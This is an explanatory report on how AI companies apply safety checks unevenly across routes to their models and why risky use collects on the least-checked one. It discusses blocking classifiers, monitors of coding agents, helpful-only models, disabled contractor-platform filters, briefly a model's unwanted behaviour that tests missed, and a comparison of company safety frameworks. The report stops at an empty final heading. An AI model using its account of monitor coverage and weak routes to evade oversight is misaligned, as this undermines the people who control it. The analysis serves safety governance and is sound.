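# Unequal safety review inside AI companies and how risky use reaches the least-checked route

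## How AI developers review models and the routes by which models are used

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large AI models, use them for their own work and sell access to them. Their staff test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and add protections such as filters, usage rules, records of use and limits on who may log in. The strictness of these protections varies considerably with how a person reaches the model. A member of the public using a chat app usually gets all of them. A company engineer, a contractor who rates answers or an outside tester may use the same model with only some of them.

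A *route* is a way of reaching or using a model, together with the checks attached to it. A large developer may run all of these:

- The public app, where anyone with an account can talk to the model.
- The developer interface, or API, through which other companies build the model into their own products. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google also sell this access.
- Staff tools, from an office chat assistant to coding agents, which write and run code with varying amounts of supervision.
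- Contractor platforms, where hired people converse with a model and rate its answers.
- Test and training environments, where the model attempts tasks so that staff or outside evaluators can measure or improve it.
- Partner access, under which chosen customers, researchers or government bodies use a model early or with fewer protections.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a February assessment of catastrophic risks from the company's models, lists the models and the routes by which they are used. Customers get the main commercial models through three cloud providers or directly from Anthropic. A variant for US national security work runs on two classified networks, and other models are used only inside the company. A product name doesn't reliably show which route a model takes. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but differ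 in their filters and in who may use them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that interprets the company's next assessment for security specialists.

### One model from training to release

One or a few research leads typically decide what a new model learns from and which skills its training should favour. In much of the later training, the model attempts coding problems and other tasks in a closed computing environment, and a scoring program rewards success. Review at this stage covers the tasks as much as the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flag faulty environments, human reviewers who assess the flags, and "environment owners" who make the repairs. When the company froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those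 in use.

A safety team then measures what the model can do, often during training. A *review threshold* is the condition that makes a check compulsory, and it can be a capability level, a public release or a new model version. Capability thresholds usually come from a company's *frontier safety framework*, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level requires. For example, Anthropic set a score of 0.8 on one long virology task as the threshold for its stronger protections. It applies those protections to Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.912, and the baseline protections to the older Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.635, though it bases this decision on several such tests.

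Anthropic says outside organisations have tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR, an independent evaluator. Test scores do not always settle whether a model poses a risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Opus 4.6 had scored close to the maximum on most of the tests relevant to whether AI could automate research, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to assess that risk.

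Staff often start using a model well before customers do. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025). That paper defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) drops the word "exclusively", because it would leave out models that are on sale and also used for sensitive work inside the company. Here, *internal deployment* means making a model available for work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it, because this broader sense is more useful for comparing routes.

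Research and engineering leads usually decide which staff projects use a new model, while a security team controls which systems the model can reach. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), an internal system may be able to read private code, write to experimental code and start training runs, and staff may be able to rewrite its standing instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused limited staff use of a model after unwanted behaviour that its tests had not captured, then restored access with new monitoring.

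Contractors start working with the model at around the same time and continue after release. They compare answers, hold conversations and write examples, which the developer uses to train the model. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among that company's sources of data. The research team that wants the ratings usually commissions them. An outside vendor often recruits the workers, so the vendor may partly decide who can talk to the model.

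Before a general launch, a product team may offer the model to a limited group of customers, and safety and security staff vet the riskier requests. For a public release, the product team prepares the launch, the safety team reports its results, and a senior executive approves or delays the release. Some companies also give a board committee a role. This is the usual division of labour, but outsiders can seldom establish who has the final say on a particular model. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose facts that are more basic still about models in internal use, such as roughly how many employees have access and how the company reviews its own practices.

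### The kinds of check

Developers train their commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and the effects of that training are part of the weights, so they remain wherever the model runs. Developers also use *production safeguards*, which are the filters, instructions, monitoring and permission checks that surround a model when customers use it. Engineers have to attach these safeguards to each route, so the same unaltered model can be well protected on one route and poorly protected on another.

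The most important filter for the gravest risks is the *blocking classifier*, a separate model that checks requests or answers and stops those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic runs these classifiers on the inputs and outputs of its stronger models to catch help with chemical and biological weapons. It does not rely on refusal training alone, because people have published many ways to bypass the refusals of most current models.

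Access limits screen people rather than content. A company can require a staff login, a background check or a colleague's approval. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve any request to access model weights. Access limits can also substitute for classifiers. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the blocking classifiers where their legitimate work requires it. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 such exemptions, and a few hundred other users also held them. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees instead of the whole organisation.

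Logging means keeping a record of requests, answers and actions. It doesn't stop any of them, but it makes later review possible. *Offline monitoring* is the review of those records after the event. It can be slower and more thorough than a filter that must answer within a fraction of a second, but it is of little use if nobody can act on what it finds. Anthropic has played down offline monitoring for chemical and biological misuse for roughly that reason. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI reviews its staff's coding-agent sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers.

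Live monitoring checks a model's actions while it is working and can interrupt it. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step may look acceptable even when the sequence does not. It can pause the session and alert the user. In August 2026, Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that blocks certain actions before they run, ends the task and calls a human.

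*Coverage* is the share of a model's total use that a given check applies to. In February 2026, Anthropic had a supervising model examine at least 10% of the code edits and commands made by its internal coding tool, for more than 90% of employees. The true coverage was higher because the supervisor also read the earlier actions in each session. Tarre puts the share of OpenAI's internal coding traffic that escaped its monitoring at under 0.1%. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures how likely a monitor is to detect a problem in what it reads.

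Sign-off is a person's explicit approval before something goes ahead, such as a release, an exemption, a change to important code, or a single command for an agent to run. Its value depends almost entirely on whether that person examines what they are approving.

### Why helpful-only models exist

A *helpful-only model* is a version trained to follow instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Companies use it mainly for testing and research. If a tester asks an ordinary model how to culture a dangerous virus and it refuses, the tester doesn't learn whether the model knows how. Someone who steals the weights or finds a way past the refusals could then use any such knowledge. Anthropic therefore produces a variant of each production model that refuses less often, and uses it to estimate that worst case. The variants also help produce training data for blocking classifiers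 and simulate users with dangerous expertise in automated tests.

Anthropic found that the helpful-only variant of Opus 4.6 almost never refused outright, and rarely refused even when written instructions told it to. The variant was also much more lenient when grading other models' cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic says it does not generally use such models as graders, in its coding tool, or for ordinary advice. This restraint matters because, as Stix and colleagues explain, an internal application built on a helpful-only model would give its users abilities that the public version withholds.

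A capability test may use a helpful-only model, switch off the production safeguards, or do both. These are separate changes because the safeguards sit outside the model. For example, a model with all its refusal training can still run with no blocking classifier in front of it.

### One request on five routes

Suppose someone asks a model for detailed laboratory help with making a dangerous pathogen more transmissible, and the blocking classifier in the public app would stop the request. The table shows what could happen to the identical request on five routes. The entries illustrate arrangements that a developer might plausibly have and do not describe any one company.

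| Route | Checks before or during the answer | Checks afterwards | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public app | Refusal training; blocking classifier | Logging; review of the account | Blocked |
| Developer interface | The same, unless a vetted customer holds an exemption | Logging; watch for stolen access keys | Blocked for most customers |
| Staff tool | Staff login; refusal training; a classifier on some tools | Logging; offline monitoring of some or all sessions | Probably refused, but a determined employee may get an answer |
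| Contractor platform | Vendor's vetting; refusal training; a classifier if the platform's settings keep it on | Logging, if the settings keep it on | Depends on the settings |
| Capability test | Approved testers only; helpful-only model; no classifier | Transcripts, which staff read in full or in part | Answered, and scored |

In the last row, the tester needs the model to answer, and a block would spoil the measurement. The two middle rows are harder to judge. An employee or a contractor seldom needs this particular answer, so the company gains little from allowing the request, and whether it gets through may depend on a setting that somebody chose for another purpose.

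### Deliberate, unenforced and unnoticed gaps

A route can lack a check for quite different reasons, and the same empty cell in a table may hide any of them.

A gap is *deliberate* when someone with the authority to loosen a rule chose to do so. Examples include Anthropic's exemptions for life scientists and its reduced safeguards for outside cybersecurity evaluators. A company often points to a *compensating control*, a different safeguard that covers the same risk. Claude Gov, the national security variant, is not required to have blocking classifiers, and in February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor how people used it. Anthropic chose to rely instead on government security clearances and isolated networks, though whether these are enough is open to dispute.

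A gap is *unenforced* when a rule applies but people do not follow it, or follow it in form only. Anthropic's internal coding tool usually asks a human to approve any command that is not on the user's allowed list, but most users had set it to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. The reviews they did carry out were weak, probably because nearly everything they saw was harmless and they had come to expect that. Human reviewers of the training environments also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A survey of the company's policies would count both checks as present.

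An *unnoticed* gap is one that nobody responsible knew about. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and that the setting that disabled them also disabled logging. Comparing routes can reveal such gaps. Anthropic regularly sends identical prompts to its own service and to two cloud platforms to see whether all three block the same content, but such a comparison covers only the routes that someone has included.

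Each label describes a rule on a particular route, and a single event can have more than one label. The contractor gap, for example, came from a setting meant only for internal use. The looser rule was deliberate there but became an unnoticed gap elsewhere. Anthropic is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. Outsiders can rarely tell which label fits because, as Kwon and Casper observe, what happens on internal routes becomes public only when the company chooses to disclose it.

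## Why risky use collects on the least-checked route

A route with few checks can lead to more harm than its share of traffic suggests, because it lets through most of the risky requests it receives and people blocked elsewhere may switch to it.

### The arithmetic of several routes

Suppose a company offers one model by several routes. Let *s*ᵢ be the share of all risky requests that arrive on route *i*, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the checks on that route stop one of them. The share of risky requests that gets through is

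Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

In words, multiply each route's share by its failure rate and add up the results.

| Route | Share of risky requests (*s*ᵢ) | Chance of a stop (*p*ᵢ) | Gets through, as a share of all risky requests | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9% | 20% |
| Staff tools | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1.6% | 36% |
| Contractor platform | 0.02 | 0 | 2.0% | 44% |
| All routes | 1.00 | | 4.5% | 100% |

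The contractor platform carries one risky request in fifty, yet it supplies 44% of those that get through.

If the company improved the public product's filter to stop 99.9% of risky requests instead of 99%, the product's failures would fall tenfold, but the total would fall only from 4.5% to 3.7%. Giving the contractor platform the same fairly weak checks as the staff tools would lower the total further, to 2.9%. Even a perfect filter on the public product would leave 3.6%, because the product supplies only a fifth of the failures in this example. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing, in which the parts of a program that stay slow restrict the gain from speeding up another part. *Amdahl's Reliability Law* points out that an identical formula expresses the weakest-link maxim of reliability engineering.

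The calculation so far assumes that nobody changes route. When some risky requests move, the total rises by the share that moves multiplied by the difference between the two routes' chances of stopping a request. Suppose a tenth of the product's risky requests, or 9% of all risky requests, moves to the contractor platform. The total then rises by 0.09 × 0.99, or 8.9 percentage points, to 13.4%, roughly triple what it was, although every check works as well as before. If the contractor platform had stopped 80% of risky requests, the same movement would have brought the total to only 4.6%.

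A stricter filter may itself cause some of this movement. In the example, going from 99% to 99.9% has no net benefit if it pushes just under 1% of the product's risky requests to the contractor platform.

Someone who can use any route faces only the lowest *p*ᵢ. Here the lowest is zero, so that person always succeeds, however good the public filter is. But few people can use every route. Most members of the public have no staff login or contractor account, so the weakest route they can use is the weakest one on sale. An engineer at the company may be able to use nearly every route. A company therefore has to work out which routes each group can reach. Where contractor accounts are hard to get, the tenth that moved in the example would be far too high.

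The formula also counts requests and ignores how much harm each one does. Multiplying each term by the average harm of a success on that route would correct for this. If a success on the public product did ten times as much harm as one elsewhere, the product would account for 71% of the harm and would deserve the company's attention first. The correction could equally raise the share of harm from staff, because they may have newer models and more of the expertise needed to use a dangerous answer. Some contractors write dangerous requests because their job is to test refusals, and most of those requests lead to no harm.

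Both inputs are hard to measure. A company can estimate *s*ᵢ only where it keeps records, so it knows least about the share of the route with the least logging. Estimates of *p*ᵢ usually come from sample requests, and a determined person will look for wording that the sample lacks. They can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had an 80% chance of being stopped, at least one of five would get through 67% of the time. Attempts are not independent, however, because a filter that stops one request will probably stop a similar one, and repeated blocks can get someone's account closed.

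### Four ways that use moves

Some people may choose a weak route on purpose, including an intruder with a stolen login or an honest researcher whose legitimate experiment keeps setting off the filter. The economist Hal Varian's 2004 paper on computer systems, *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models a contest between one defender and one attacker in which the chance of failure depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacks continue. A check can therefore deter attacks without being perfect, but the comparison applies separately to every route the attacker can reach. Deterring attacks on the public product does not protect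 a contractor platform that has no check.

Deadlines can push people onto a less-checked route even when they have no wish to avoid review. An engineer who must show a working demonstration tomorrow might use a test environment because the approved staff tool needs a colleague's sign-off for each new connection and the test environment does not. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) describes how thousands of such choices add up. Rules leave people some freedom in how they do their work, and people use it to try small variations. Their wish to save effort pushes those variations away from heavy workloads, and management's pressure to save money pushes them away from financial failure. Both pressures also push towards the limit of safe practice, so work drifts there without anyone deciding that it should.

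Rasmussen adds that nobody notices because, in a system with several layers of protection, breaking one layer usually has no immediate effect while the others still hold. How far each person can safely go therefore depends on what people in other departments have done to the remaining layers, which that person seldom knows. Something similar could happen with an AI model. If refusal training turns away most dangerous requests, a team that runs the model without its blocking classifier will see few dangerous answers and may conclude that the classifier was unnecessary. Another team may be relying on that classifier to justify a model that refuses less often.

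Rasmussen based this account largely on investigations of industrial and transport accidents, such as the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. Investigators study organisations that failed, so their findings are of little help in estimating how many others drifted without an accident or resisted the drift. A simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the behaviour Rasmussen described. It shows that the proposed pressures are enough to produce drift, but it doesn't measure how common drift is.

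New uses can also inherit a default or an exemption set for an old one. Suppose a safety team switches off the classifier for a test by five people. Months later, an engineer copies the configuration to set up a project for five thousand contractors. Nobody has decided that the contractors should work without the classifier, and the person who approved the original exemption may not know that the project exists. In the formula, *p*ᵢ stays the same while *s*ᵢ grows. The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms arose in much the same way.

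Old exemptions also pile up. NASA issued a written waiver whenever it decided to fly the space shuttle with a part that did not meet a requirement. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that several safety groups thought the agency was more likely to waive a requirement than to fix the problem. Most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from a clear-out after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Safety advocates objected more to the number and age of the waivers than to particular ones, because managers could no longer keep track of them all.

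Finally, an exception can become the normal standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book on the Challenger accident. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarises her argument. The O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, had been damaged on earlier flights. Each time, engineers worked out the cause and made repairs, including a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade their managers.

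These engineers held reviews and looked at the evidence, but they compared new damage with the damage they had accepted last time, so the standard moved a little with each flight. Unlike many of the people in Rasmussen's account, they were not cutting corners to save effort. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on the Challenger and Columbia accidents, stresses how reasonable this seemed. The shuttle was still experimental, something unexpected happened on every mission, and people who see anomalies all the time do not read one more as a warning. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a similar history. Its *History As Cause* (2003) reports that insulating foam may have come off on every shuttle mission, and that foam from one spot had come off on about 10% of the flights with usable evidence.

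Something similar can happen with exemptions from a model's filters. A team gets one for an urgent project, nothing bad happens, and the next team cites the first project as evidence that the exemption is safe. But a record without incidents is weak evidence when the danger is rare. If each exemption carried a 1% chance of a serious incident, there would still be an 82% chance of no incidents across twenty exemptions. An AI company may also have less evidence than NASA did, because engineers could recover the boosters and inspect the seals, whereas a company may never learn that somebody used a dangerous answer.

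### Why the weak route stays weak

A company could prevent much of this by strengthening its worst route, and economists have studied why a group might fail to do so. A *public good* benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for combining individual contributions into a public good. Under the ordinary rule, the contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as with a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest counts, as when many people search for a cure and one success is enough for all. Varian illustrates the rules with a city's defences, which might depend on the total work put into one wall, the wall's lowest point, or the highest of several walls.

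A company's routes follow a mixture of these rules. When users can't change routes, the formula above is a weighted sum, and each improvement helps regardless of the others. For anyone who can choose freely, only the protection on the weakest route counts. The more easily people can move between routes, the closer the company comes to a weakest-link control, in which the weakest protection determines the strength of the whole set.

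People tend to free ride on public goods, contributing too little because they can rely on others. Hirshleifer concluded that this temptation is smaller under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who slacks lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the idea with a sequential procedure and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule.

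Suppose, following Varian, that two teams each choose an effort, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and that protection works with probability *P*, which depends only on the smaller effort. Team *i* values working protection at *v*ᵢ, and each unit of effort costs it *c*ᵢ. Neither team gains by exceeding the other's effort, but each will match it up to the point where another unit would cost more than the extra protection is worth to that team. Any equal level of effort from zero up to the lower of the two teams' limits is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither team gains by changing its effort alone. Even the best of these equilibria stops at the limit of the team with the lower ratio of benefit to cost.

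As an illustration with invented numbers, let *P* = 1 − e^(−*x*), so that each extra unit of effort adds less protection. A team working alone would stop when *P* reaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is its unit cost of effort and *v* is the value it places on protection. If the public product's team values protection at 20 times its unit cost, it would be willing to go to 95%. If the contractor platform's team has the same costs but values protection at only twice its unit cost, it stops at 50%, which is the most the two teams achieve without coordination. A manager who counted both teams' costs and benefits would choose 91%, because the contractor team's work also benefits the product team, which the contractor team ignores when it decides alone.

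Companies often protect public products much better than other routes, presumably because customers, journalists and regulators are watching those products. Each team also has its own reasons to protect its route. The model fits AI companies badly here, because it implies that the product team would see its extra effort wasted and also drop to 50%. It is more useful for explaining why a weak route stays weak, because the team that could repair it has to do the work while most of the benefit goes to others.

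Adding teams can lower reliability. Varian finds that when teams have different costs, reliability under the weakest-link rule depends on the team with the highest cost, and each added team might have a still higher one. If all the teams are identical, adding more makes no difference. When one team acts first and the others can see what it did, the teams settle on the best of the possible equilibria, which may help explain why Harrison and Hirshleifer got such good results.

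Varian's remedy is a standard of due care, in which a court sets a required level of care and charges only those who fall below it. This can work better than making a party pay for every failure, which does not in general produce the right effort under the weakest-link rule because the result depends on both parties at once. Each party also knows what to expect of the other. Inside a company, a written minimum for every route could serve the same purpose if teams that miss it bear some of the loss.

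### Experiments on minimum effort

Even when everyone would gain from a higher minimum, people may not trust one another to provide it. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested this with groups of 14 to 16 students, who each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, sets out the design and the results. In dollars, each student earned

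0.60 + 0.20 × (the group's lowest effort) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. After every round, the students learned the group's lowest effort.

Choices varied widely at first but fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72% of the students had reached the lowest effort. They understood the game, since 84% chose 7, the highest effort, as soon as the experimenters made effort free, and 96% had reached it within five rounds. When effort became costly again, 84% fell to the lowest level within five rounds, despite their recent success.

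Doubt about other people explains the collapse better than greed does. Suppose a student thinks that either all the others will choose 7 or at least one will choose 1. The student does better with 7 than with 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. That requires being just over 50% sure of a single partner, but about 95% sure of each of 15 others who decide independently. The results fit this reasoning. When the same two students stayed together, 90% of them reached the highest effort within seven rounds, while pairs that changed every round showed no clear trend.

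The weakest-link rule also matters. In related experiments, pay depended on the group's median effort, and the groups, mostly of nine, settled near their starting effort level. Under that rule, one careless person can't ruin the result. Crawford uses a simplified game to explain why the weakest-link rule is so fragile. Once one member of a large group switches to low effort, low effort becomes the better choice for everyone else.

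In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) studied how groups get out of this trap. They put students in imaginary firms of four, and each student chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of a 40-hour week. Everyone received a flat wage and a bonus that depended on the fewest hours anyone in the firm worked hard. The bonus was small for the first ten rounds, and by the tenth the minimum was zero in 45 of 58 firms. The experimenters, acting as managers, then raised the bonus in most firms and kept it the same in the rest as a control.

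Of the 48 firms whose bonus was raised, 33 had a higher minimum effort ten rounds later, while the control firms did not improve. A large increase worked no better than a small one. Brandts and Cooper (2006), the published version, reports the same pattern. Under the initial bonus, a student who worked ten hours more had to be about 94% sure that each colleague would do the same to expect a gain. The largest bonus cut this to roughly 75%, which should have made a difference if students were weighing the odds alone. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal that everyone should move together. Still, of the 38 firms that started from a minimum of zero and received an increase, only 15 ended with all four students at full effort, and 11 remained at zero.

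### Do these results apply to teams with managers?

In the 1990 experiment, nobody could speak, give an order or replace a person who refused to cooperate. Managers can do all of this, so the collapse to the lowest effort probably exaggerates what happens in a well-run company. *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2007) supports this view with a version of the game in which managers could send messages to employees. Communication raised effort more than changes in pay did. The most effective managers asked for a specific, high level of effort, pointed out that everybody would benefit and implied that the pay was good.

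Real managers can also lack information that both experiments provided. Everyone in the experiments learned the lowest effort after each round. Brandts and Cooper didn't tell their managers whose effort it was, but even the lowest effort alone can be more than a senior executive knows. A company may not know its own minimum, as happened at Anthropic with its contractor platforms, and a manager can't ask for a higher minimum on a route that nobody has examined.

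The rewards also differ. Every student earned more when the whole group worked hard, so the students only needed to trust one another. The people who run a contractor platform may gain almost nothing from stricter checks and still be held responsible for the delays. They are closer to the contractor team in the example built on Varian's model, and a message about shared benefits may not persuade them. For the same reason, the finding that a small bonus works as well as a large one probably does not apply to them. A small bonus can signal a change to people who already want it, but it may not compensate a team for work it has good reason to avoid.

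How long an improvement lasts is also uncertain. When Brandts and Cooper later cut the bonus in 19 firms, 10 kept the same minimum effort. After the deepest cut, the average fell sharply but stayed above where it had started. Rasmussen is much less optimistic about safety campaigns, which he thinks work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. The difference may be that the students saw the reward for high effort in their earnings every round, whereas a team that checks its route carefully sees delays and, if all goes well, no incident. Review inside an AI company looks more like the situation Rasmussen describes.

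In Brandts and Cooper's main experiment, the students saw a list of all four efforts, without names. In a related experiment, they saw only the lowest effort, and firms were much less likely to recover after the bonus rose. When everyone can see that two or three colleagues have already raised their effort, joining them is less risky. The same may be true of teams that can see which checks run on one another's routes.

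## What company safety frameworks require before internal use and before release

A company that wanted one written minimum for all its routes would probably put it in its frontier safety framework. But many of these frameworks first focused on release, and companies have added rules on internal use later, piecemeal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development.

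### Six frameworks compared

The table covers six of those companies. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are based on METR's comparison and the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July assessment of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. *Misalignment* here means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

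| Framework and date | What triggers review | Internal use and development | Who decides, and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | A risk report every three to six months; an extra analysis for a significantly more capable public model | Internal models count if their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; some vetted users are exempt from classifiers |
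| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Critical capability brings safeguards during development; High cybersecurity capability brings them before large-scale internal use | Leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; requirements may change if a rival releases a risky system |
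| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical Capability Levels, and a lower level that gives early warning | High-risk internal use counts once a model reaches the early-warning level for stealth and situational awareness | No clearly identified body can halt a deployment independently of executives |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (in force by June 2026) | High or Critical risk, judged against threat scenarios | Regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | High-risk models may go out, and Critical ones may stay in development, with mitigations |
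| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (as of December 2025) | Low, medium, high or critical risk in weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Includes conditions for halting development | Qualitative thresholds, which Microsoft chose for their flexibility |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (20 August 2025) | Numerical thresholds for malicious use and loss of control | No public plan for monitoring internal use | No procedure links a breached threshold to a decision on deployment |

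These frameworks are the companies' own policies. Anthropic and OpenAI cover legal requirements in separate documents, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to compare each new public model with those for which it has already published an analysis. The comparison covers risks from chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and automated AI research for public models, but only the last two for models in internal use. A model that surpassed its predecessors only in biology could therefore need a new analysis on release but not while staff were using it. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model after determining that its risks are significantly greater, and staff may be using the model throughout. The company's next regular report must then explain how it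 decided to start internal use and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

Anthropic recommends its strictest measures on insiders to the whole industry and does not promise to follow them alone. It thinks that once models can automate AI research, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help from the models in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require usage rules and controls that apply to contractors, senior engineers and the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models.

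OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. A High model needs security controls during development but needs safeguards against misuse only before deployment. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

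Cybersecurity has a stricter rule. A model that reaches the High level in this category needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, such as a second model that monitors its actions, human approval of those actions, or a log that nobody can edit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 revision, welcomed the attention to internal use but objected that no other category triggers these safeguards and that the framework generally does not say how confident OpenAI must be that they work.

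OpenAI has since had to apply the Critical level. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described revising the framework as future work. By then OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and much of the work involving the model was still on hold until that work met stricter security rules. The threshold apparently led to restrictions before release, although OpenAI was also responding to a separate security incident.

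Final decisions usually rest with executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy, approve each risk report and any resulting plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve if the case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but have no veto. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the leadership. The leadership can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end that power.

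Several companies have also weakened their promises to halt development. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind first promised to put deployment or development on hold when its safeguards fell short. In the second version of its framework, a response "may involve" doing so, and later versions contain no such commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop at the Critical level with one to develop with mitigations. These changes matter particularly for internal use, because a rule for halting development can apply before anyone proposes a release.

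### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute also surveys companies about *broad internal deployment*, which it defines as many teams having access to a model for normal use, as opposed to *development access*, where only teams testing or developing the model can use it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai returned the survey for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). In 2026, Meta took part but xAI did not. The table names a company only where the wording of an answer or the institute's commentary confirms who gave it.

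| Question | 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did outside safety tests finish before broad internal use? | OpenAI: after. One company: before. Another: before for tests of cyberattack, situational awareness and scheming | OpenAI: after. One other company: before |
| What testing or risk management does broad internal use require? | OpenAI: additional safeguards at the Critical level. One company: no formal requirements. Another: the same effort as for release | OpenAI: described its monitoring of coding agents. Z.ai: formal rules, less strict than for release |
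| Which safeguards apply? | Anthropic: depends on the product, classifier, type of harm and use. One company: misuse filters and restricted access to helpful-only models. Another: the same restriction, and logs kept for at least 30 days | Anthropic: the same answer. Z.ai: misuse filters, 30-day logs, analysis of all internal use, and live monitoring that can edit suspicious outputs |

*Scheming* means covertly pursuing unintended goals. OpenAI gives some outside testers early versions of its models, so its answer about timing does not rule out earlier outside testing. But broad internal use began before those tests were complete, and the institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of such use before it begins.

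The answers are too patchy to show a trend, because different companies took part each year, companies could skip questions, and Z.ai commissioned no outside tests of its 2026 model. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. That advocacy is a better reason to be cautious about the institute's grades than about its survey, in which companies describe themselves.

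A company can answer such a survey accurately without revealing a gap. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it monitored all standard internal use of coding agents, but in August it disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools. Anthropic answered that its safeguards depend on the product and the use, which is consistent with both good coverage and the gap on its contractor platforms. It would be more useful to ask companies how much of each route each safeguard covers.

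### Why review at release may come too late

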